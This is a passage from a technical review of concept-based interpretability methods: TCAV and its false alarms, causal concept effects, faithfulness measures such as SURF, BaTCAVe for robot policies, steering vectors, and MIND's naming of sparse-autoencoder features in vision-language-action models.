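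The finite step did less well on pictures of clothes with altered textures, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly and the derivative 53%. Pfau and colleagues attributed this to the way changing the texture moved different images' activations in different directions. By their measure, the best single direction captured only 24–44% of the change, depending on the layer, so no step along one CAV can imitate it well.

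They also looked for false alarms, using pairs that should be unrelated, such as texture and the class "great white shark". TCAV with its usual t-test found a significant effect in every layer. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels, retrains the CAV and repeats the scoring to estimate which scores would arise by chance. This lowered the rate of significant results to 60% for the derivative and 13% for the finite step, before any correction for multiple tests. It isn't certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but a test that always finds a significant effect can't show whether the network uses a concept.

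Instead of adding the concept, one can remove it. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the CAV:

a′ = a − (a · v)v,

where v has length one. The outcome it measures is the margin between two classes, which shows whether the concept favours one over the other.

The choice of distance matters for both operations. The unscaled difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, is a natural unit because adding it once moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one. Moving the same distance in random directions shows how much change to expect from any disturbance of that size.

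### Changing the concept in the input

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is an image and E is an average over images. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent and leaves everything else in the image alone. Without it, the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain the concept with photographs that don't, and those may differ in many other ways.

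In their simplest test, Goyal and colleagues used the same task as the ICS experiment, telling horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. When they recoloured each test bar, the network gave the same answers, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the maximum.

They attribute the score to the correlation between colour and class, and the snow and skis example shows how this can happen. If the examples of "red" are mostly horizontal, the CAV for red partly points towards "horizontal", which the network certainly uses.

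With other mixtures, the network did use colour. Goyal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting an object into some of them.

| Test | Concept's share in each class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
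| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the effects of concepts. That is slightly unfair, because a TCAV score is a share of images, not an estimate of a change in probability. Within each test, concepts with larger effects generally score higher. The exception is the test on the bars with 90% and 10% red, where a concept with no effect scored higher than one with an effect of 0.39.

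Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found similar false alarms with photographs of skin. They took a classifier trained on images without a microscope lens and tested it on data in which they had added a lens to some of the melanoma images. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the total importance of all concepts, as measured by a linear classifier, rose to as much as 12%. Two CAV-based scores were high throughout.

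Causal effects are difficult to measure because the edited images can be hard to make. Recolouring a bar is easy, but it is much harder to replace a male doctor with a woman in the same pose and clothes. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce such pairs of images. When it generated both images from scratch, the estimates for the bars were within 0.05 of the true effects. When it edited a given image, some estimates were much too low, such as 0.04 instead of 0.39.

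A generator can also learn the correlation that the test is supposed to remove, for example by adding snow whenever someone asks for skis. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a random label should have almost none. Failing either check is a good reason to discard the estimate, though passing both doesn't prove it right.

A concept's measured effect also depends on what "everything else" includes. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measure the causal effects of concepts on language models that read, for instance, job applications. They specify which concepts influence which, change one, and let the change spread to the others before a language model writes the new text. Changing an applicant's education might then change the later jobs as well. Goyal and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed, so the two procedures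 can give different effects for the same concept, and a report should state which one it used. Toker and colleagues compared several families of concept explanations with the effects they had measured and found that even the best left a lot of room for improvement.

### The 2026 study of faithfulness measures

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) examines how researchers measure faithfulness. It studies methods that discover concepts without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, so it does not include TCAV or network dissection.

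Many existing measures delete the most important concepts first and treat a large drop in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero may leave part of it behind or disturb other concepts. Deletion can also produce images or activations unlike any the network normally processes, so its output on them may mean little.

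Other measures test whether the network's output can be reproduced from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja tested two of these. Both rebuild the layer's activations and then run the rest of the original network, which is far more than a reader of the explanation could do. Neither uses the explanation's importance scores for its concepts, and both check only one class per image.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the logit of each class i by simple addition:

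ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cₖ,

where cₖ is the strength of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for the class. SURF then compares all the predicted logits with the real ones, and does the same for the class probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on a perfect explanation, the weights of the network's own last layer. They then randomised the importance scores, and later the concepts as well. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 with random importance scores, and to 0.883 when the concepts were also random. One of the two older measures still gave a perfect result with random importance scores. A version of the other matched the network's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the fully random one.

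The table shows SURF's results for seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Fully random explanation | 0.883 | 1.3% |

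The ranking of the methods changed somewhat with the task. For face attributes, MCD, which represents each concept by several directions, had a smaller logit error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16). Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

SURF's results for some methods depend on treating their importance scores as weights in a sum. CRAFT gets its scores from a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a concept matters but doesn't guarantee that the scores add up to a logit. Its probability error is close to that of a random explanation, but it matched the network's top class for 90.6% of images, so the error probably reflects the wrong scale more than meaningless concepts. SURF also works only at the last layer, where the network itself is linear.

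The ranking does not cover TCAV or network dissection. SURF could not score either method as it stands, because neither a TCAV score nor an IoU is a weight in a sum that should reproduce the logits. The randomisation test still applies. Any check should give a clearly worse result for random units or directions than for the ones under study.

The objection to deletion applies both to removing units and to projecting out a CAV, but it is weaker when the damage is specific. Removing 20 units ruined the recognition of ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, which general disruption would not do. Keeping only 20 of the 512 units is a far more unnatural change, yet the network kept most of its ability to recognise ski resorts. A broad fall in accuracy would be much harder to interpret, and in that case it helps to replace the activation with its average, or with its value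 on another image, instead of zero.

### Using the scores to choose what to check

The best argument for network dissection is that its labels suggest which units to test first. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test them all. In the church generator, switching off the first set of units chosen by label removed half the trees.

A unit's concept labels also help predict which class depends on it. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a simple model used each unit's overlap with every concept to predict which of 365 classes would be harmed most by removing the unit. It was right for 38.7% of units in networks it had not seen, slightly better than a model that used the unit's correlation with the classes themselves. The labels were not enough on their own, since the model was trained on removal experiments from other networks.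 Still, a list of units sorted by concept is a much better starting point than a random one. Its main limitation is that it misses concepts that no single unit represents well.

TCAV can test twenty concepts in an afternoon with a few dozen pictures of each, while a causal test needs edited image pairs for every concept. In the tests with bars and rooms, every concept with a real effect scored above 0.7. TCAV also gave false alarms for concepts with little or no effect, but a follow-up check can catch those.

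A low TCAV score does not rule out that the network uses the concept. If a concept raises the logit for half the images and lowers it for the rest, the score is 0.5, even if both effects are large. An auditor worried about a particular concept, such as a patient's sex, should therefore run the causal check whatever the score.

Rane and colleagues recommend the same division of labour for their method, ICON, which estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the others. Where concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the strongest one. This keeps the list of candidate concepts short but may miss a weaker concept that the network uses.

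Rane and colleagues applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In the final layer, ICON pointed mainly to sex, while ordinary linear classifiers also suggested several health-related concepts. They then retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, but the result supports the suspicion that the original network had mostly learned to recognise sex.

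## Adapting concept vectors to robot decisions

A robot's policy, the network that turns its observations into actions, usually doesn't output scores for classes like "zebra", so TCAV needs some changes before it can explain the policy's outputs. The policy of a robot arm, for example, might output seven numbers at every time step: how far to move the gripper along three axes, how far to turn it about three axes, and how far to open or close it.

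In *BaTCAVe* (Bayesian Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) adapted TCAV to robot decision policies and attached an uncertainty to each score. They first released the paper as *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* and retitled it in an October 2025 revision. The results below are from the 2024 version.

### From a class to an action

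Concept vectors can be defined for networks that output continuous control signals, though Sagar and colleagues write otherwise. Kim and colleagues learn the CAV from a layer's activations alone, and TCAV uses the output only when it takes a derivative. A steering angle has a gradient just as a logit does, and the study of spoken-English graders described earlier used a numerical grade. But TCAV also uses the class to choose which output to differentiate and which inputs to average over, so a robot policy needs another way to make both choices.

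BaTCAVe uses an action concept, which is a rule about the policy's outputs. For a gripper that moves right and down while open, the rule is

C_A = (dx/dt > 0) ∧ (dz/dt < 0) ∧ (d > 0.5),

where x is the horizontal position, z the height, d the gripper's opening, and ∧ means "and". Rules can also use "or" and "not". An input concept is what TCAV simply calls a concept: a property such as "dark", defined by a collection of example inputs. The two have different groundings, since an input concept gets its meaning from examples and an action concept from numerical thresholds.

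The rule works well for selecting the moments to explain, but it does not determine which number to differentiate. The rule's own gradient is zero nearly everywhere, because a rule is either true or false and a tiny change in the activations almost never switches it. In the experiments with reported scores, each rule concerns a single output, which the analyst can differentiate. The rule above involves three outputs, and adding them up requires weights, because a centimetre of movement and a centimetre of gripper opening are not equally important.

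If z increases upwards, a positive sensitivity of the vertical movement means that the concept makes the arm descend less. To explain a downward movement, the analyst should therefore differentiate −z.

The size of an effect on a robot has a physical meaning, since a steering change of ten degrees matters and one of a hundredth of a degree does not. BaTCAVe, like TCAV, counts positive derivatives and ignores their size. A robot's action also changes what it observes next, so a derivative at one time step covers only the immediate effect, which the policy may then correct or allow to grow.

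### A distribution of concept vectors

TCAV trains a classifier and takes its weights as the CAV. BaTCAVe instead estimates how plausible every possible CAV is, given the examples.

1. Choose an action concept, and keep the P test inputs for which the policy's action satisfies it.
2. Record a layer's activations on M examples of the input concept and M contrast examples.
3. Start with a prior, a normal distribution over vectors v that represents what is known before seeing the examples.
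4. Apply Bayesian logistic regression. For an activation vector a, the model puts the probability that it came from a concept example at 1/(1 + e^(−v·a)). Bayes' theorem combines this with the prior:

   p(v | labels) ∝ p(labels | v) · p(v)

   The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over CAVs after seeing the examples.
5. Approximate the posterior, which has no simple formula, by a normal distribution q(v). Variational inference does this by adjusting q until its divergence from the true posterior is as small as possible.
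6. Draw R vectors from q. For each test input and each vector, record a 1 if the sensitivity is positive and a 0 if not.
7. Report the average of these P × R votes as the score, with their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

   s̄ = (1/PR) Σₚ Σᵣ 1[∇f(xₚ) · vᵣ > 0]

For example, suppose the posterior is centred on (0.6, 0.8) with an independent standard deviation of 0.3 in each entry, and an input's gradient is (−0.5, 0.6). The sensitivity then averages 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(0.25 + 0.36) = 0.23. It is positive for about 78% of the sampled vectors, so the input contributes 0.78 to the score. Plain TCAV with the central vector would count it as 1.

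Because q is normal, the share of positive votes for an input can be computed without sampling, as Φ(m/s), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the input's sensitivity. This has the same form as the smooth vote of Schnoor and colleagues, with the standard error taken from the posterior.

Sagar and colleagues interpret the score together with the accuracy of the concept classifier on held-out examples.

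| Case | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-base | Low | Any | Do not trust the explanation; try other concepts |
| Imprecise | High | High | Several explanations are possible |
| Precise | High | Low | Highly trustworthy |

The user sets the thresholds. An engineer debugging an assembly-line arm can be lenient, while a legislator approving a self-driving car should be strict. In the second case, the method cannot distinguish too little information from conflicting information.

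"Highly trustworthy" is too strong for the third case. The classifiers that detected horses without training on one were fairly accurate, and a Bayesian version could be accurate and certain about the wrong feature.

### What a posterior adds to repeated runs

Sagar and colleagues also say that concept vectors come without uncertainty estimates. But TCAV has provided a form of uncertainty estimate from the start, through its repeated runs and significance test, and Piratla and colleagues had already put error intervals on concept explanations in 2023.

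The posterior is computed from both the concept and the contrast examples, so it reflects the error from having only a few concept examples, which the repeated runs don't measure. It also needs one fit instead of hundreds, and it works when the analyst has only one set of contrast examples.

The uncertainty in the concept score depends on the prior as well as the data. Suppose a layer has 1,024 activations and the analyst has 100 examples. At least 924 independent directions are then perpendicular to every example, and the labels contain no information about the concept vector v along them. The posterior along those directions is the same as the prior, so a wider prior makes the score more uncertain even with the same data.

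Logistic regression also treats the examples as independent. Consecutive frames from a robot's camera are nearly identical, so fifty frames from one drive may contain little more information than two or three. The posterior would then be much too narrow. Taking each example from a different drive avoids most of this problem.

The posterior also does not correct the direction, because its vectors are still classifier weights, which Pahde and colleagues found can follow unrelated noise. The standard deviation does not replace a comparison with meaningless concepts.

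### The robot that learned dark against light

The first experiment used a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Sagar and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs, replaced its last layer with two outputs, "obstacle" and "free", and trained it on 175 images of each. The obstacle was always an orange box, and the network reached 100% validation accuracy. This network is a classifier, so TCAV would have worked on it unchanged.

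Twenty engineering students with at least a year of experience training neural networks received a description of the setup and some of the training images, then said what they thought the network had learned. Many thought it had learned to recognise orange. But BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score than orange, which suggests that the network mainly distinguished dark objects from light ones.

To check this, Sagar and colleagues gradually changed the brightness of the orange box and recorded how the network's confidence changed. The result supported the importance of darkness. This test is the most convincing part of the paper because it changes the concept in the input and doesn't depend on the CAV. However, they don't report a test that recolours the box while keeping its brightness constant, so their results show that brightness matters, but not that it matters more than orange.

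The two scores are hard to compare directly because the examples for "dark" were contrasted with light images, and those for "orange" with images in which every pixel had a random colour. A classifier can separate an orange picture from such noise by its smoothness alone, so the CAV for orange may partly represent "smooth". The survey shows that people guess wrongly from a description, but it does not show that the scores help them guess better, because the students never saw any BaTCAVe scores.

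When Sagar and colleagues trained only the last layer instead of the whole network, orange became more prominent relative to darkness, which was closer to what they had wanted. The scores also rose as the obstacle in the example images got farther away. In a network trained on a variety of obstacles, darkness no longer stood out from lightness, which suggests that the shortcut came from using a single box.

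### Robot arms and the meaning of ± 0.49

The second experiment had continuous outputs. Sagar and colleagues trained policies to imitate demonstrations of three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a peg. The inputs were 19 to 23 sensor values describing the object and the gripper's position, orientation and opening width. For each action concept, they selected the inputs for which one of the seven outputs was in its top 75%. The table shows some of the scores.

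| Task and output | Object | Gripper position | Gripper orientation | Gripper opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, X | 0.84 ± 0.31 | 0.42 ± 0.40 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.42 ± 0.49 |
| Lift, Z | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.39 ± 0.48 |
| Can, X | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.49 | 0.96 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Can, Y | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.70 ± 0.41 | 0.24 ± 0.43 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Nut, X | 0.64 ± 0.47 | 0.59 ± 0.49 | 0.44 ± 0.49 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
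| Nut, Z | 0.005 ± 0.07 | 0.54 ± 0.49 | 0.51 ± 0.49 | 0.85 ± 0.35 |

Sagar and colleagues conclude from the high object scores that accurate information about the object helps the arm do its task. But the rows for "Can, Y" and "Nut, Z", which appear only in their appendix, have object scores of almost exactly zero. Read like a TCAV score, a zero means that moving towards the object concept consistently lowers the output, not that the object is irrelevant. The positive direction of an axis is arbitrary, so a movement score of 0 is as strong a result as a score of 1, and only scores near 0.5 suggest no consistent influence.

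The uncertainties have a simpler problem, which a calculation on the published figures reveals; it is not part of the paper. If a vote is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.42, this is √(0.42 × 0.58) = 0.49, which matches the uncertainty reported for several entries with that mean. It is also the largest possible standard deviation for values between 0 and 1 with that mean. About three-quarters of the 81 entries in the full table are within 0.02 of their maximum. For these entries, the uncertainty adds almost no information beyond the mean. One entry, 0.28 ± 0.73, exceeds its maximum of 0.45 and must be a mistake.

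The standard deviation of single votes combines variation across inputs with disagreement among the sampled vectors, which an engineer would want to keep apart. Suppose every sampled vector gives a positive sensitivity for the same half of the inputs and a negative one for the other half. The vectors then agree completely, and the policy responds to the concept in opposite ways in different situations. If instead half the vectors give a positive sensitivity for every input and the rest give a negative one, the standard deviation is the same, but even the direction of the effect is unknown.

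| Situation | Mean score | SD of single votes | SD of the vectors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ, vectors agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inputs agree, vectors differ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column separates the two. It is the standard deviation, across vectors, of each vector's average vote over the inputs.

The choice of layer may have made this worse. In the arm experiment, Sagar and colleagues tested the final linear layer, where each output is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every input. Each sampled vector therefore gives all inputs the same sign, and its score can only be 0 or 1. Using the action concept to select inputs would have no effect either, because the gradient would stay the same. Entries such as 0.90 ± 0.17 and the plots in which scores change over time do not fit this account, so the actual calculation may have differed.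 Testing an earlier layer, with a nonlinear function between it and the output, avoids the issue.

### Concepts made from sensor readings

A picture of stripes can serve as an example of the concept "striped" for an image model, but a list of sensor values has no obvious equivalent. To build an example of the concept "object", Sagar and colleagues kept the 10 to 14 real values that describe the object and replaced the rest with random numbers. The contrast examples consisted entirely of random numbers.

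The CAV therefore separates real object readings from random ones. But every input the policy receives in normal use contains real object readings, so the concept is always present. It is unclear what moving towards the concept would mean for the arm. An engineer can't tell from a high score whether the policy responds to the object's position, its orientation or its distance from the gripper.

The random numbers can also introduce features of their own. An orientation is encoded as four numbers whose squares must add up to 1, and four random values almost never meet this condition. If the random values are larger than real readings, the CAV may partly represent "small values". Nicolson and colleagues describe the usual contrast set as a random sample of realistic inputs, which avoids both problems.

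Sensor logs allow better concepts with almost no manual work, because a rule can label every time step. For "object to the left of the gripper", the rule needs only the recorded positions of the object and the gripper. The contrast examples are time steps with the object on the right, matched as closely as possible on everything else.

With so few inputs, it is also easy to test the policy directly by replacing the object readings at one time step with those from another and measuring how much the action changes. If the policy ignores the object, the action will stay the same. The new combination of inputs must be physically possible, or the policy will be responding to a situation it could never encounter.

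### Commands and driving

In the third experiment, a policy lifted the cube using a camera image and a written command. The language concepts were ten commands such as "Lift the box", ten strings of gibberish, and the ten verbs on their own. Sagar and colleagues found that the verb mattered more than the rest of the command while the arm was lifting. All ten commands end in "the box" and most are near-synonyms, so the experiment can't show whether the policy would use the noun to choose between objects. For the image concepts, the researchers blurred everything except one item, such as the table, but the resulting scores were highly uncertain.

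The fourth experiment used a simulated car that had learned to steer and accelerate by trial and error. The action concept was a steering angle above 2, and the input concepts were the colours black (for the road), green, and orange (for traffic cones). The car pointed off the road at around step 35, and the score for black rose at around step 41 as the car steered back. Sagar and colleagues interpret this as the policy recovering by focusing on the road.

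The comparisons between concepts are less clear. Black scored only 3–5% higher than green, so the policy's reliance on the road is clear only in comparison with orange. Random images scored 1.93 times as high as cones, and a concept that scores lower than random images should count as untested. The researchers attribute the weak result to the cones covering only a few pixels, and they list such small concepts as a limitation of the method.

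They also used the scores to look for the source of the network's errors. The mean score was 0 at the last convolutional layer and 0.822 at the last fully connected one. They concluded that the errors did not come from the convolutional part, so the policy needed more training rather than a better image encoder. The scores don't support that advice, because neither measures mistakes and scores can differ between layers even in an accurate network.

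Sagar and colleagues name as their main limitation that the explanations are only as good as the concepts someone chooses to test. They planned to develop automatic concept discovery for robots. ML Anthology's publication list for Ransalu Senanayake, one of the researchers, includes a 2025 paper on generating concepts with vision-language models and a 2026 paper on finding robots' vulnerabilities.

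### Measuring how far the output moves

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studies networks that predict where cars and pedestrians will go next. These networks do not drive, but their outputs are continuous, and the experiment measured both the sign and the size of a concept's effect.

Their concepts came from rules applied to recorded motion, such as "low speed" or "turning left", so nobody had to label examples. For each pair of opposite concepts, they took the differences between the two groups' activations and extracted the main direction as a vector. They then added multiples of this vector to the activations and measured the predicted speed. After they refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a setting of −50 lowered the predicted speed by roughly 50%, and other settings within ±50% matched the change in speed almost as closely.

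The autoencoder only slightly improved the fit to a one-to-one line, raising R² from 0.969 to 0.984. The training data mattered far more, as the same kind of network trained on another collection of traffic recordings had an R² of only 0.275.

The calibrated vector also helped correct predictions. Taş and Wagner slowed the recorded future movements in a test set by about half, a change the network had not been trained to expect. Applying the vector at −50 reduced the average prediction error by nearly two-thirds. This is a favourable test because the vector produces exactly this kind of slowdown, and by a known amount.

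Even a large, well-calibrated effect cannot establish which of several related concepts a vector represents. The vector for speed lay only 10.9 degrees from the vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle", a cosine similarity of 0.98, and 11.5 degrees from the vector for acceleration. Adding any of the three therefore changes the activations in nearly the same way. Taş and Wagner expected this similarity, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians.

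*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) applies steering to robot policies that take images and instructions as input. It uses the outcome of a task as the concept, comparing activations from successful and failed attempts. A soft filter over many directions replaces the single vector.

### Concepts about future actions

A concept can also describe what the agent will do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The moves are discrete, but a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

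For each square of the board, they defined two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values, including "never". The labels come from watching the agent finish the puzzle, so they depend on its behaviour as well as on the board.

Linear classifiers predicted both concepts from just the 32 activations at the matching square. They did far better than classifiers that received the board itself, which suggests that the network, rather than the classifiers, had computed the concepts. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then steered the agent into carrying out a different plan by changing the activations to represent it.

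This is stronger evidence than a BaTCAVe score because it combines decoding, a baseline and a change in behaviour. Bhardwaj and colleagues, by contrast, failed to steer a robot controller. The Sokoban board helped a great deal because its squares match positions in the network and every future move has an exact label.

### Building the concepts into the policy

All these methods examine a finished network. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) instead describes changing a network so that it bases its decisions on named concepts. The researchers started with a planner that scores several candidate paths and picks the best. They replaced its last layer with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new layer that scores each path from the concept outputs alone. Driving performance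 in simulation changed by less than 1%.

The concept outputs certainly affect the decision in this design, but their names may be wrong. On held-out data, the average precision was 23%, so most detections of a concept were false alarms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31.

Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a real car on closed roads. In one place, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The car still braked after the team removed the cone, so the driver's explanation was wrong. The team did not identify what in the scene triggered the "stopped vehicle" output.

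In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist while the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner had ignored the cyclist, and a separate rule-based system had stopped the car. The low reading had already made the driver more cautious, which was the right response. In an online study of 120 people based on three such events, those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken beliefs than those who saw generic explanations (an average rating of 3.37 against 5.46). The study used only events in which the concept explanations had proved useful, so it does not show how often they would mislead.

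*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to measure how much of a continuous output each concept causes. The tasks include controlling a simulated car and an aircraft that follows another using pitch and roll commands. The aircraft's concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Each concept has its own vector, whose length represents how present the concept is and whose direction represents the form it takes.

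The contribution of concept j is the output with only that concept switched on, minus the output with every concept switched off:

Δⱼ = h(only j) − h(none).

If "climb" alone adds 0.3 to the pitch command and "lag pursuit" alone adds 0.1, the two together should add 0.4. Networks do not normally behave this way, so Rountree and colleagues train theirs to do so. They penalise any difference between the sum of the concepts' separate contributions and their combined contribution, and require the concepts that are present to reproduce the expert's action together.

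Training also penalizes the network when switching on an absent concept changes its output. This conflicts with the steering experiments, where such a change is evidence that the network uses the concept. The penalty trains the network to ignore "dive" when it is switched on during a climb, although a pilot might reasonably expect it to lower the nose.

The added layers learn to imitate the original policy, but the measured contributions describe only the added layers. The explanations therefore apply to the aircraft in flight only if the modified network controls it.

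## Naming the internal features of robot policies

BaTCAVe tests one chosen concept against one kind of action. Other researchers start with the parts of a policy, as network dissection does, and look for the recorded fact that each part tracks. The robot's log replaces Broden, since a simulator or sensors can record the gripper's position, its movement and what it holds at every time step.

### Neurons in small policies and probes in large ones

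Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, did this for compact policies, which have few enough neurons to examine one at a time. They treat each neuron as follows:

1. Run the policy, and record the state of the world and the neuron's response at every time step.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the response from the state. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single measurements, such as whether a pendulum's angle is below some threshold.
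3. Join the tests along each route through the tree with AND. One route might be "angle below 0.2 AND swinging left".
4. Train a classifier that maps the neuron's response back to a route, so that the description is available on a real robot, where the true state may be unknown.

The tree builds its own concepts from thresholds, so nobody has to supply a list. But it describes every neuron, including those with no clear meaning, so Wang and colleagues also measure how neatly neurons and routes match. One measure, the mutual information gap, is how much more information the best-matching neuron gives about a route than the next best one. In classic control tasks, it had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.51 with how short the explanations were. The correlations for their other two measures were between −0.15 and 0.16, so those measures are weak indicators of whether a person will find the policy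 easy to explain.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are far larger policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, outputs each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs text. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 joins a vision-language network (the backbone) to a smaller network (the action expert). The action expert refines random noise over several steps into a sequence of upcoming actions.

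Linear classifiers, or probes, were an early tool for studying these models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues (2025) decoded object positions and actions from OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy at most layers. Molinari and colleagues (2025) then probed the same model for changes from one state to the next. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines the match between a robot's representation and a person's partly by how well a linear map recovers the person's representation from the robot's.

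Recovering a concept in this way does not show that the policy uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) changed the instructions given to five VLAs. A probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

### How MIND names a feature

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), the closest robotic counterpart to network dissection. MIND trains a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and labels the learned features instead of the original units. For layer 20 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about fifty are active at each token. A token is a patch of the image, a word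 of the instruction or a part of the upcoming action, and MIND encodes each one separately.

Ahmed and colleagues fixed the list of concepts before examining any activations. State concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper near the bowl", describe the present. Decision concepts describe the upcoming action's direction along each axis and the command to the gripper. The simulator labels every frame. On a physical robot, the labels come from the arm's joints, sensors in the hand and object outlines drawn by a segmentation model. A check of 30 demonstrations found no wrong labels.

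A feature fires when its activation exceeds a set fraction of its largest recorded value. For a feature that fires on the set F and a concept that is true on the set X,

precision = |F ∩ X| / |F|,  recall = |F ∩ X| / |X|.

The naming rule has four steps:

1. Try every concept at four firing levels: 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the feature's maximum.
2. Keep the pairs of concept and level with a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings.
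3. Name the feature after the remaining concept with the highest recall. If no pair remains, the feature gets no name.
4. Test the name on held-out episodes at the same firing level. The same minimums apply, and the firings must come from at least five episodes, with no episode supplying more than half of them.

The held-out episodes for OpenVLA covered eight unseen starting positions of nine tasks, plus a tenth task that no part of the method had used. Network dissection does not include a similar retest on held-out data.

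### The rule compared with IoU

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 frames. The table compares four candidate names.

| Concept | Frames where true | Shared frames | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 900 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Arm moving down next | 1,500 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 150 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Bowl on the table | 6,000 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

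Network dissection would select "gripper near the bowl", which has the highest IoU but is false on 40% of the frames where the feature fires. MIND rejects that name for low precision and "bowl on the table" for low recall. It selects "gripper closing next" from the two remaining names.

The three measures are linked by

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

A feature that just meets MIND's minimums of 0.9 for precision and 0.05 for recall has an IoU of 0.0497, so every feature that passes would also exceed network dissection's cutoff of 0.04. But a feature with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05 would also exceed that cutoff, with an IoU of 0.05, even though its label is wrong 95% of the time.

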